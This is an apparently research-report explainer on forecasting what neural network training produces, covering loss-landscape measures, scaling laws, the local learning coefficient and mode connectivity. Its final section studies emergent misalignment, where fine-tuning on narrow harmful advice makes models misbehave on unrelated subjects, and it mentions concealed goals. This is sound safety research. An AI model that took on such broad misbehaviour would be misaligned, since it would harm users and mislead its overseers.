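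The evidence that the networks compute different functions is fairly strong, but it doesn't show how much behaviour changed. The networks all reached similar accuracy, but two classifiers that are each right on 92% of images could agree on every image or disagree on as many as 16%, depending on whether their mistakes coincide. A forecaster who doesn't know which network training will produce could still predict its accuracy, but might fail to predict its answer on a particular image.

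### Linear networks, solved exactly

The path of training has an exact solution in a few models. The best known is the linear network. Any linear map splits into separate patterns, called *singular modes*, each of which links one direction in the inputs to one direction in the outputs with some strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode learns independently. With one hidden layer, each mode behaves like the earlier linear network with two weights, a and b, except that its target is s, so its loss is ½(ab − s)². With very small steps, the learning dynamic is

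a′ = b(s − ab),  b′ = a(s − ab).

The quantity a² − b² never changes, because its two parts always grow at the same rate. The sum a + b never changes sign, because its rate of change is (a + b)(s − ab). These facts determine the destination. Training ends where ab = s, and if c is the initial value of a² − b², the final weights satisfy

a² = ½(c + √(c² + 4s²)),  b = s/a,

with a positive if a + b started positive and negative if it started negative. From a = 2 and b = 0, with s = 1, the run must end at a ≈ 2.058 and b ≈ 0.486. The only starts that fail are those with a + b = 0, which lead to the saddle at the origin. For this model the whole landscape is known.

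The timing is also known. If a and b start equal, their product u obeys u′ = 2u(s − u), whose solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

where u₀ is its initial value. Starting from 0.001, a mode of strength 3 is half learned at t ≈ 1.3, one of strength 1 at t ≈ 3.5, and one of strength 0.1 at t ≈ 23. The loss therefore falls in stages, with long plateaus before the weaker modes appear.

Furman and colleagues explain that this model learns each mode independently, so it can't use what it learns early as a building block for something later, which real networks seem to do. It can represent only linear functions, which rules out targets like parity. The solution also depends on tiny steps, and one of Sohl-Dickstein's six fractal boundaries came from a linear network with large learning rates.

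### Very wide networks

The other solvable case is a network whose layers are extremely wide. With the usual scaling of the starting weights, each weight then needs to move so little that the output is almost a linear function of the changes. Let e be the list of errors on the n training examples. Under gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors,

e′ = −Ke,

where each entry of the matrix K is the dot product of two gradients, those of the network's output on two training examples. In the limit of infinite width, K stays constant throughout training. It is called the *neural tangent kernel*. An error pattern that is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue κ shrinks in proportion to e^(−κt). By t = 5, a pattern with κ = 1 has fallen to 0.7% of its initial size, while one with κ = 0.01 is still at 95%.

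If K has no zero eigenvalues, training ends with the output on a new input x equal to

f₀(x) + k(x)K⁻¹(y − f₀),

where y contains the targets, f₀ the initial outputs, and k(x) the dot products between the gradient for x and those for the training examples. No simulation is needed. For 50,000 images and one output, K has 2.5 billion entries, which is manageable. For a trillion words of text it would have 10²⁴.

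This limit lacks feature learning, and Furman and colleagues also raise a computational objection to it. The output on a new input is a sum over all the training examples, so a kernel method that needs an enormous amount of data to learn a function also needs an enormous sum to evaluate it. Such a method can't reproduce what makes real networks puzzling, which is that they can learn functions that are quick to evaluate but very slow to learn.

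Kwok and colleagues cite earlier work in which a linear approximation of this kind described training well once an initial chaotic phase had ended. A forecaster might therefore run training through that phase and calculate the rest. This would save most of the steps, but the calculation would have to handle the size of K and stay accurate until the end of training.

### Forecasting the loss alone

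Developers of large models usually forecast something much coarser, the average loss. UK AISI credits work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 with documenting precise *scaling laws* that relate loss to model size and computing power, and notes that nobody has a mechanistic explanation for them. A simple scaling law has the form

L = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and A and α are constants. A developer trains small models, fits the three constants and extends the curve to a larger C.

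This can work without finding a minimum, because very different minima can have nearly the same loss. In the earlier example with 2¹⁰⁰ minima, almost every run ended with a loss between 87 and 94. Averaging also helps, since one network's advantage on some examples offsets its disadvantage on others.

Some errors, such as a small one in the exponent α, change the forecast only slightly. Suppose the part of the loss above E is now 1. With α = 0.05, the forecast is that a thousand times more computation will lower it to 0.71. If the true exponent is 0.055, it will fall to 0.68.

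Mistakes about E matter more. Suppose the true law is L = 1.7 + C^(−0.15), and a developer has measured losses of 2.70 at C = 1 and 2.06 at C = 1,000. A curve with E = 0 also fits both points, but at C = 1,000,000 it predicts a loss of 1.56 when the true loss is 1.83. Near C = 30 the two curves differ by only 0.06, so the developer could use a third measurement there to tell them apart only if random variation between runs was smaller than that. A close fit to small models is therefore weak evidence about much larger ones unless the measurements also determine E precisely.

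Even a perfect forecast of the average loss leaves most behaviour undetermined. If a harmful behaviour affects one prediction in a million, changing the loss on those predictions by 10 changes the average by 0.00001, and no scaling law is accurate enough to predict a change that small. To forecast the behaviour, someone would have to measure it directly in models of several sizes and find that it also follows a regular curve. UK AISI asks, for example, whether simple scaling laws could predict the scale at which signs of concealed goals rise sharply, and it knows of no earlier work on this question.

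## Measuring the loss surface around trained networks

After training a network, researchers can measure how sharply the loss curves around it, how many nearby parameter settings do almost as well, and whether a low-loss path connects it to another trained network. None of these measurements gives the size of a basin, but they might help explain why training finds one solution and not another.

### Curvature

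The Hessian's eigenvalues, which measure the curvature of the loss, make up its *spectrum*. The Hessian of a network with p weights has p² entries. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23 million weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁴, which is too many to store.

Fortunately, one can multiply the Hessian by a vector v without writing the matrix down. It is enough to compare the gradients a small step ε to either side of the current weights w:

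Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε.

For the one-weight loss (w² − 1)² at w = 1, with ε = 0.1, the gradients at w = 1.1 and w = 0.9 are 0.924 and −0.684. Dividing their difference by 2ε gives an estimate of 8.04, and the true second derivative is 8. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) computes Hessian-vector products exactly, using two backward passes through the network. One product takes about 5 seconds for ResNet-50 with 128 images on an Apple laptop-class processor.

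The *Lanczos method* estimates eigenvalues from such products. In the version that *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) sets out, it starts with a random unit vector q₁ and computes Hq₁. The dot product of q₁ and Hq₁ is α₁. Subtracting from Hq₁ its component along q₁ leaves a remainder of length β₁, and scaling that remainder to length 1 gives q₂. Later steps do the same, subtracting the components along all the earlier vectors. After m steps, the α's go on the diagonal of an m × m matrix and the β's go just above and below it. The eigenvalues of this small matrix approximate the most extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian, and its eigenvectors show how much of the spectrum lies near each eigenvalue.

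Suppose that a 2 × 2 Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 3, and that q₁ points halfway between their eigenvectors. Then both α's are 2 and β₁ is 1, so the small matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvalues are also 1 and 3, so the method recovers the whole spectrum. With billions of weights, m steps still give only m values, so the method is much better at finding isolated extreme eigenvalues than at resolving the closely spaced ones in the middle.

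The largest model measured this way is an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. *HessFormer* (2025) had earlier measured a model with 70 billion. For the larger model, Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, ran ten Lanczos steps, which need about 20 gradient computations, on Wikipedia text in pieces of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). They found large negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves steeply downward, and infer that the model had not memorised the text. The result doesn't show that training stopped at a saddle, because the loss on this text is not the loss that OpenAI minimised.

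The step size ε can also create or hide structure in the measured spectrum. If the step is too large, the curvature changes along it, and if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the gradients. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Granziol and Juarev found clear isolated eigenvalues for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Anyone who tried only one step size could mistake numerical noise for a property of the loss surface. Using 30 times as much data, by contrast, hardly changed the spectrum.

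Many methods save computation by treating each layer's curvature separately and ignoring the interactions between layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this approximation on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors. The error averaged 94% of the size of the correct product. In a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model that they had fine-tuned, it was 121%, and the approximate products had almost no directional similarity to the correct ones. A forecaster can't safely replace the full calculation with a sum over layers.

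### Sharpness and scale

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is a common measure of a minimum's *sharpness*. Since the 1990s, researchers have observed that networks at flat minima tend to do better on new data, which suggests that sharpness might help predict behaviour. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that most definitions of sharpness can't explain this by themselves, because rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharper without changing the network's outputs.

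For a linear network with weights a and b and loss ½(ab − 1)², the Hessian's only non-zero eigenvalue at a minimum is a² + b². This eigenvalue, the sharpness, is 2 at a = b = 1 but 100.01 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the network multiplies every input by 1 in both cases.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) accepts the objection to simple definitions of flatness but argues that flatness helps networks generalise, because a flat minimum keeps the borders between classes away from the training data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat networks can generalise perfectly in synthetic tasks. Flatness seems to be a useful sign of good generalisation among networks trained in similar ways, but not a requirement for it.

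Sharpness is more firmly connected to the learning dynamic. Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size η overshoots by more at each step if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so training can settle at a = b = 1 but not at a = 10 and b = 0.1. Measuring sharpness can therefore rule out some minima for a given step size, but it doesn't show which of the remaining minima training will reach.

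### Degeneracy

The Hessian is also uninformative about directions where the curvature is zero. For example, the losses w² and w⁴ both have their minimum at 0, but only w⁴ has zero curvature there. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the weights with acceptable loss run from −0.01 to 0.01 for w² and from −0.1 to 0.1 for w⁴, an interval 10 times as wide. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, they run from −0.0001 to 0.0001 for w² and from −0.01 to 0.01 for w⁴, which is 100 times as wide.

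In general, the first width is proportional to ε^(1/2) and the second to ε^(1/4), where ε is now the tolerance. The exponent is the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined for any local minimum. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

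where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a positive whole number, which is 1 in simple cases. If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2. Degenerate directions, in which the loss rises more slowly than a square or not at all, make it smaller. Halving the tolerance increases the number of bits needed to specify an acceptable setting by about λ.

Smooth, reversible changes of variables don't alter the LLC, so it avoids the rescaling problem. For the loss ½(ab − 1)², the LLC is ½ at every point where ab = 1, however sharp the loss is there.

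The only known exact method for calculating an LLC is intractable in general, according to Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, a random process explores nearby settings and visits each with probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²),

where n is the number of data points, β is 1/ln n, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

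nβ × (average loss at the sampled settings − loss at w*).

Without the pull, this average is exactly ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. The more degenerate the minimum, the more easily the process can move around without raising the loss.

In practice, each step of the process follows the gradient on a small batch of data and adds the pull and some random noise, so it takes about as much computation as a training step. The pull keeps the process from moving to another minimum, but it also biases the result. With n = 10,000 and γ = 1,000, the expected estimate for w² is 0.34 instead of 0.5. The analyst has to choose γ, and no value is right for every network.

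Deep linear networks are the main test of the accuracy of LLC estimates, because their true LLCs have recently been calculated. Lau and colleagues estimated these values closely in networks with up to 100 million weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five sampling methods on deep linear networks and found that the most accurate was one that adapts its step size to each weight. They also note that no theorem guarantees these results. The basic sampler provably diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance, as it does far from the minima of deep linear networks. Accuracy on linear networks is encouraging but doesn't establish accuracy on transformers, whose true LLCs are unknown.

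Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) can be used to compare similar networks even when the true values are unknown. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimated LLCs and higher accuracy on new images. Most of the training losses had reached zero, so the loss alone could not be used to tell these networks apart.

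Evidence from larger models comes from compression experiments. If a wide range of weight settings gives almost the same loss, rounding the weights should do little harm. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and recorded how many distinct values each weight needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of 0.98 (where 1 is a perfect fit).

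Both quantities grow during training, so some correlation was expected, though not such a straight line. The tolerance was also large, whereas the LLC describes the limit of very small tolerances. A rise of 0.5 in the loss multiplies the probability of each correct token by about 0.61 on average. Urdshals and colleagues say the main limitations are that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

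### Using the LLC to compare solutions

There is a theory of how the LLC affects which solution a learner prefers, but it applies to Bayesian learners. Such a learner considers all settings at once and weights them by how well they fit the data. For large n, its preference between two regions depends mainly on

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region, and the region with the lower total wins. Suppose that one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another but an LLC lower by 10. The simpler solution wins until n reaches about 117,000, and then the more accurate one takes over. If gradient descent behaved in the same way, measuring L and λ for both solutions would tell a forecaster how much data it takes to change the outcome.

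Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for similar transitions in ordinary training. They tracked the estimated LLC of a language model with about 3 million parameters and divided training into five stages at the points where the LLC levelled off. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow one another, then common longer phrases. In the next two stages it formed an *induction circuit*, a mechanism that continues a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of it in the text. Repeated runs gave similar stages. In a second, smaller transformer trained on regression problems, the LLC revealed stage boundaries that statistics from the Hessian did not.

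This is good evidence that the LLC changes when a model's internal workings change. It doesn't show that the LLC can forecast those changes, because Hoogland and colleagues located the stages by smoothing the LLC curve and finding where it flattened, which requires data from both sides of each boundary. They also say that the connection between the Bayesian theory and ordinary training is not yet understood.

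### The volume of similar networks

The LLC describes how fast the volume of good settings shrinks but not how large it is. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the size in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They define a region around a trained network that extends along every straight line up to the first point where the predictions differ from the original network's by more than a fixed amount. The *local volume* is the probability that a random draw from the distribution of starting weights lands in this region.

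For Pythia-31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimated this probability at about 1 in 10^(360,000,000). They allowed an average *KL divergence* of 0.01, which is a small difference between the two networks' predicted probabilities.

The basic procedure is to pick a random direction, find the distance r at which the predictions have changed too much, and repeat this for perhaps 100 or 1,000 directions. With n weights, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, and a Gaussian starting distribution requires only a modified formula. Finding each distance takes a few evaluations on a small sample of data, and 20 passages of text were enough for Pythia-31M.

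Averaging over every direction would give the correct volume, but a realistic sample misses almost all of it. With a million weights, a direction in which r is 1% larger contributes 10⁴³²¹ times as much. The total therefore depends on directions so rare that the sample almost certainly contains none of them.

An ellipsoid shows how large the error can be when estimating volume from random directions. If half its semi-axes have length 1 and half have length 10, its volume equals that of a ball with radius √10 ≈ 3.16, the geometric mean of the semi-axes. But in almost every random direction, the distance to the surface is close to 1.41, because the short axes largely determine this distance. With 1,000 dimensions, a typical estimate is too small by a factor of about 10³⁵², and taking a million samples instead of a thousand would hardly help.

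Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the change in odds. They guess which directions are flat from the running record of each weight's gradient sizes kept by Adam, a common training algorithm. This raised their estimates substantially. An overestimate by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a larger estimate is almost certainly closer to the truth. The final figure is still a lower bound, and they don't know how far below the truth it is.

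Local volume seems to carry information about generalisation. In one experiment, researchers trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one normally and one with an extra objective that made it do badly on held-out images while still fitting its training data. The second network ended with a smaller local volume, even when measured on training images that both networks handled equally well. However, its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training and fell below it only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images also began to deteriorate.

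A more ambitious claim, the *volume hypothesis*, is that training favours some solutions mainly because they take up more of the space of weights. The ratio of two local volumes would then give the odds of the two outcomes, but a local volume measures the set of networks that already behave like the trained one, not the set of starting points from which training reaches them. Suppose the starting weight in the one-weight network with minima at −1 and 1 is drawn uniformly between −2 and 4. The low-loss intervals around the two minima have equal probability, but training reaches 1 twice as often as −1.

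The estimates are also far too rough to give odds. An error of one part in a million in the exponent for Pythia-31M changes the probability by a factor of 10³⁶⁰. Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead measuring the set of starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which would give the probability a forecaster wants.

Researchers can estimate that probability for small networks by training them many times. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts and counted how often each pattern of answers on a set of test inputs appeared. Sampling this way measures the probability directly, but it misses rare outcomes and would take too much compute for a large language model.

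### Paths between networks

Two trained networks are *mode connected* if some path between their weights keeps the loss low throughout. The easiest path to check is a straight line, which takes perhaps 20 or 30 evaluations of the loss. A difference in neuron order alone can raise the loss along this line, so researchers first try to match the order of the neurons in the two networks, as Kwok and colleagues did.

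To align two trained networks with one hidden layer, researchers measure the mismatch between each neuron in the first network and each neuron in the second, such as the squared distance between their weights, and look for the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total mismatch. Standard algorithms solve this in about h³ steps for h neurons, so a layer of 1,000 neurons takes roughly a billion steps, even though there are 1,000! possible pairings. With several layers, the best pairing for each layer depends on the pairings in neighbouring layers, so practical methods can miss the best combination.

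*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends the procedure to models that send each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. It pairs the experts first, then the neurons within them, and finds low-loss lines between fine-tuned models.

Reordering neurons does not always remove the barrier between two networks. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, report that earlier researchers had to make ResNet-20 up to 32 times as wide to get a low-loss line by this method. This may explain why reordering didn't remove the barriers that Kwok and colleagues found after changing a single starting weight. Transformers also have other symmetries, meaning other ways to change the weights without changing the output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accounts for these and finds lines with little or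 no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between independently trained image classifiers. A barrier that remains after alignment therefore doesn't prove that two networks are in separate low-loss regions, because the alignment may have missed a symmetry.

In a few cases, it is possible to prove whether minima are connected. In the linear network with two weights, a and b, the minima form two curves, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Any path between the curves must pass through a = 0, where the loss is ½. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that for linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices and at least two neurons per layer, reordering neurons is enough to connect any two minima.

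A low-loss path between two networks also doesn't prove that they behave alike. Ito and colleagues explain that in a wide enough merged network, each layer's output is close to a weighted sum of the outputs of the two original layers. The merged network could therefore run two different solutions side by side with little interference.

Knowing that minima are connected is also not enough to predict where training will stop. In the linear network with two weights, all the minima with a and b positive are connected, but the starting point determines which one training reaches. If these minima behaved differently on new inputs, predicting that behavior would require knowing the starting point as well as the connected set.

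### Two-dimensional plots

Pictures of loss surfaces with hills and valleys show a two-dimensional slice through a space with millions of dimensions. To make one, a researcher chooses two directions from a trained network and computes the loss on a grid. A 50 × 50 grid takes 2,500 loss evaluations.

With random directions, the plot shows roughly the average curvature, so it can hide a saddle. Suppose a network with a million weights is at a saddle where the Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of −10 and 999,900 of 0.01. The loss falls steeply in 100 directions, but the average eigenvalue is about 0.009, so almost any random slice looks like a shallow bowl with the network at the bottom. Hoogland and colleagues note that random slices similarly hide degeneracy, because the directions with non-zero curvature determine the shape of the plot.

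Choosing the directions deliberately avoids that averaging but introduces other problems. A plane through three trained networks may show high barriers between them even when a low-loss path connects them outside that plane, so the plot can only show that a barrier exists on the plane itself. Rescaling the weights can also make a valley look narrower or wider.

### Which solution does fine-tuning find?

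Some experiments on language models come closer to a forecast that matters for safety. Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model by training it on a small set of further examples. If the examples are harmful in one narrow way, such as bad medical advice, the model may begin to behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before this result was published found it highly unexpected.

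A model that gave bad advice only about medicine would fit the examples just as well as one that changed more broadly. Fine-tuning therefore has at least two solutions, a narrow one and a general one, and the question is why it often finds the general one.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, studies this effect in a simple setting. The researchers produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, by adding a *rank-1 adapter* to each of only nine layers. A rank-1 adapter changes a matrix of weights by the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, the adapter has 10,000 numbers to train instead of 25 million.

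Later work by the same group compared the two solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution, and adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects produced the narrow one. The researchers measured efficiency, meaning how low the loss on the harmful examples is for a change of a given size, and stability, meaning how little the loss rises when random noise disturbs the change. The general solution was more efficient and more stable.

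A small calculation shows why efficiency could decide the outcome. Let the amount of bad advice be 2g + m on medical questions and 2g on all others, where g and m are weights that start at zero. The factor of 2 means that the original model represents "a request for advice" twice as strongly as "a medical question". Fine-tuning requires 2g + m = 1. The narrow solution, g = 0 and m = 1, has size 1, while the general solution, g = ½ and m = 0, has size ½. Gradient descent on the squared error moves g twice as fast as m and stops at g = 0.4 and m = 0.2. The model then gives bad advice at a level of 0.8 on non-medical questions, which were never in the training data.

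If the original model instead represented "a medical question" three times as strongly as "a request for advice", the same training would stop at g = 0.1 and m = 0.3, and the level on other subjects would be only 0.1. The dataset is the same in both cases, so the result depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

How the network trains also matters. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a simple kind of network that can end at either the solution with the smallest sum of squares or the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, depending on the scale of its starting weights. In the example, minimising absolute values would give a level of 1 on other subjects in the first case and 0 in the second.

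The stability test is less informative in this model, because the loss (2g + m − 1)² has the same curvature everywhere, so noise harms both solutions equally. In a real adapter, stability also depends on scale. Multiplying the column by 10 and dividing the row by 10 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but changes how sensitive it is to noise in each, as in Dinh and colleagues' objection. A fair comparison must either add the noise to the product or first put both adapters on the same scale.

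So far, these measurements explain the outcome more than they predict it. The researchers already knew that fine-tuning tends to find the general solution, and they obtained that solution by running the process whose outcome they would have had to predict. The comparison would have been a prediction if someone had made it before the first experiments, or had fixed the same measures in advance and then used them to identify which new models and datasets would produce the effect.

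Such a test is possible because many models don't show the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Soligo and colleagues produced it in a much smaller model, so the training data, the fine-tuning method and the definition of "consistent" probably all affect the count. If the general solution is more efficient in every model, efficiency alone can't explain why most of the 12 didn't learn it.

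The small calculation above also does not match the timing in real models. In the calculation, bad advice on other subjects grows in step with bad medical advice from the beginning, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Comparing two finished solutions must therefore leave out something that happens in training the real models.

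A forecaster could measure efficiency and stability in models where both solutions are available, set a cut-off, and predict the outcome for new models before fine-tuning them. The predictions would have to beat some simple rules. On the 12 models in that study, always predicting no consistent misalignment would have been right 10 times. Model size alone had a correlation of 0.67 with the severity of the misalignment, which accounts for about 45% of the variation. The measurements add nothing to a forecast based on size unless they predict better than size does on models that weren't used to set the cut-off.
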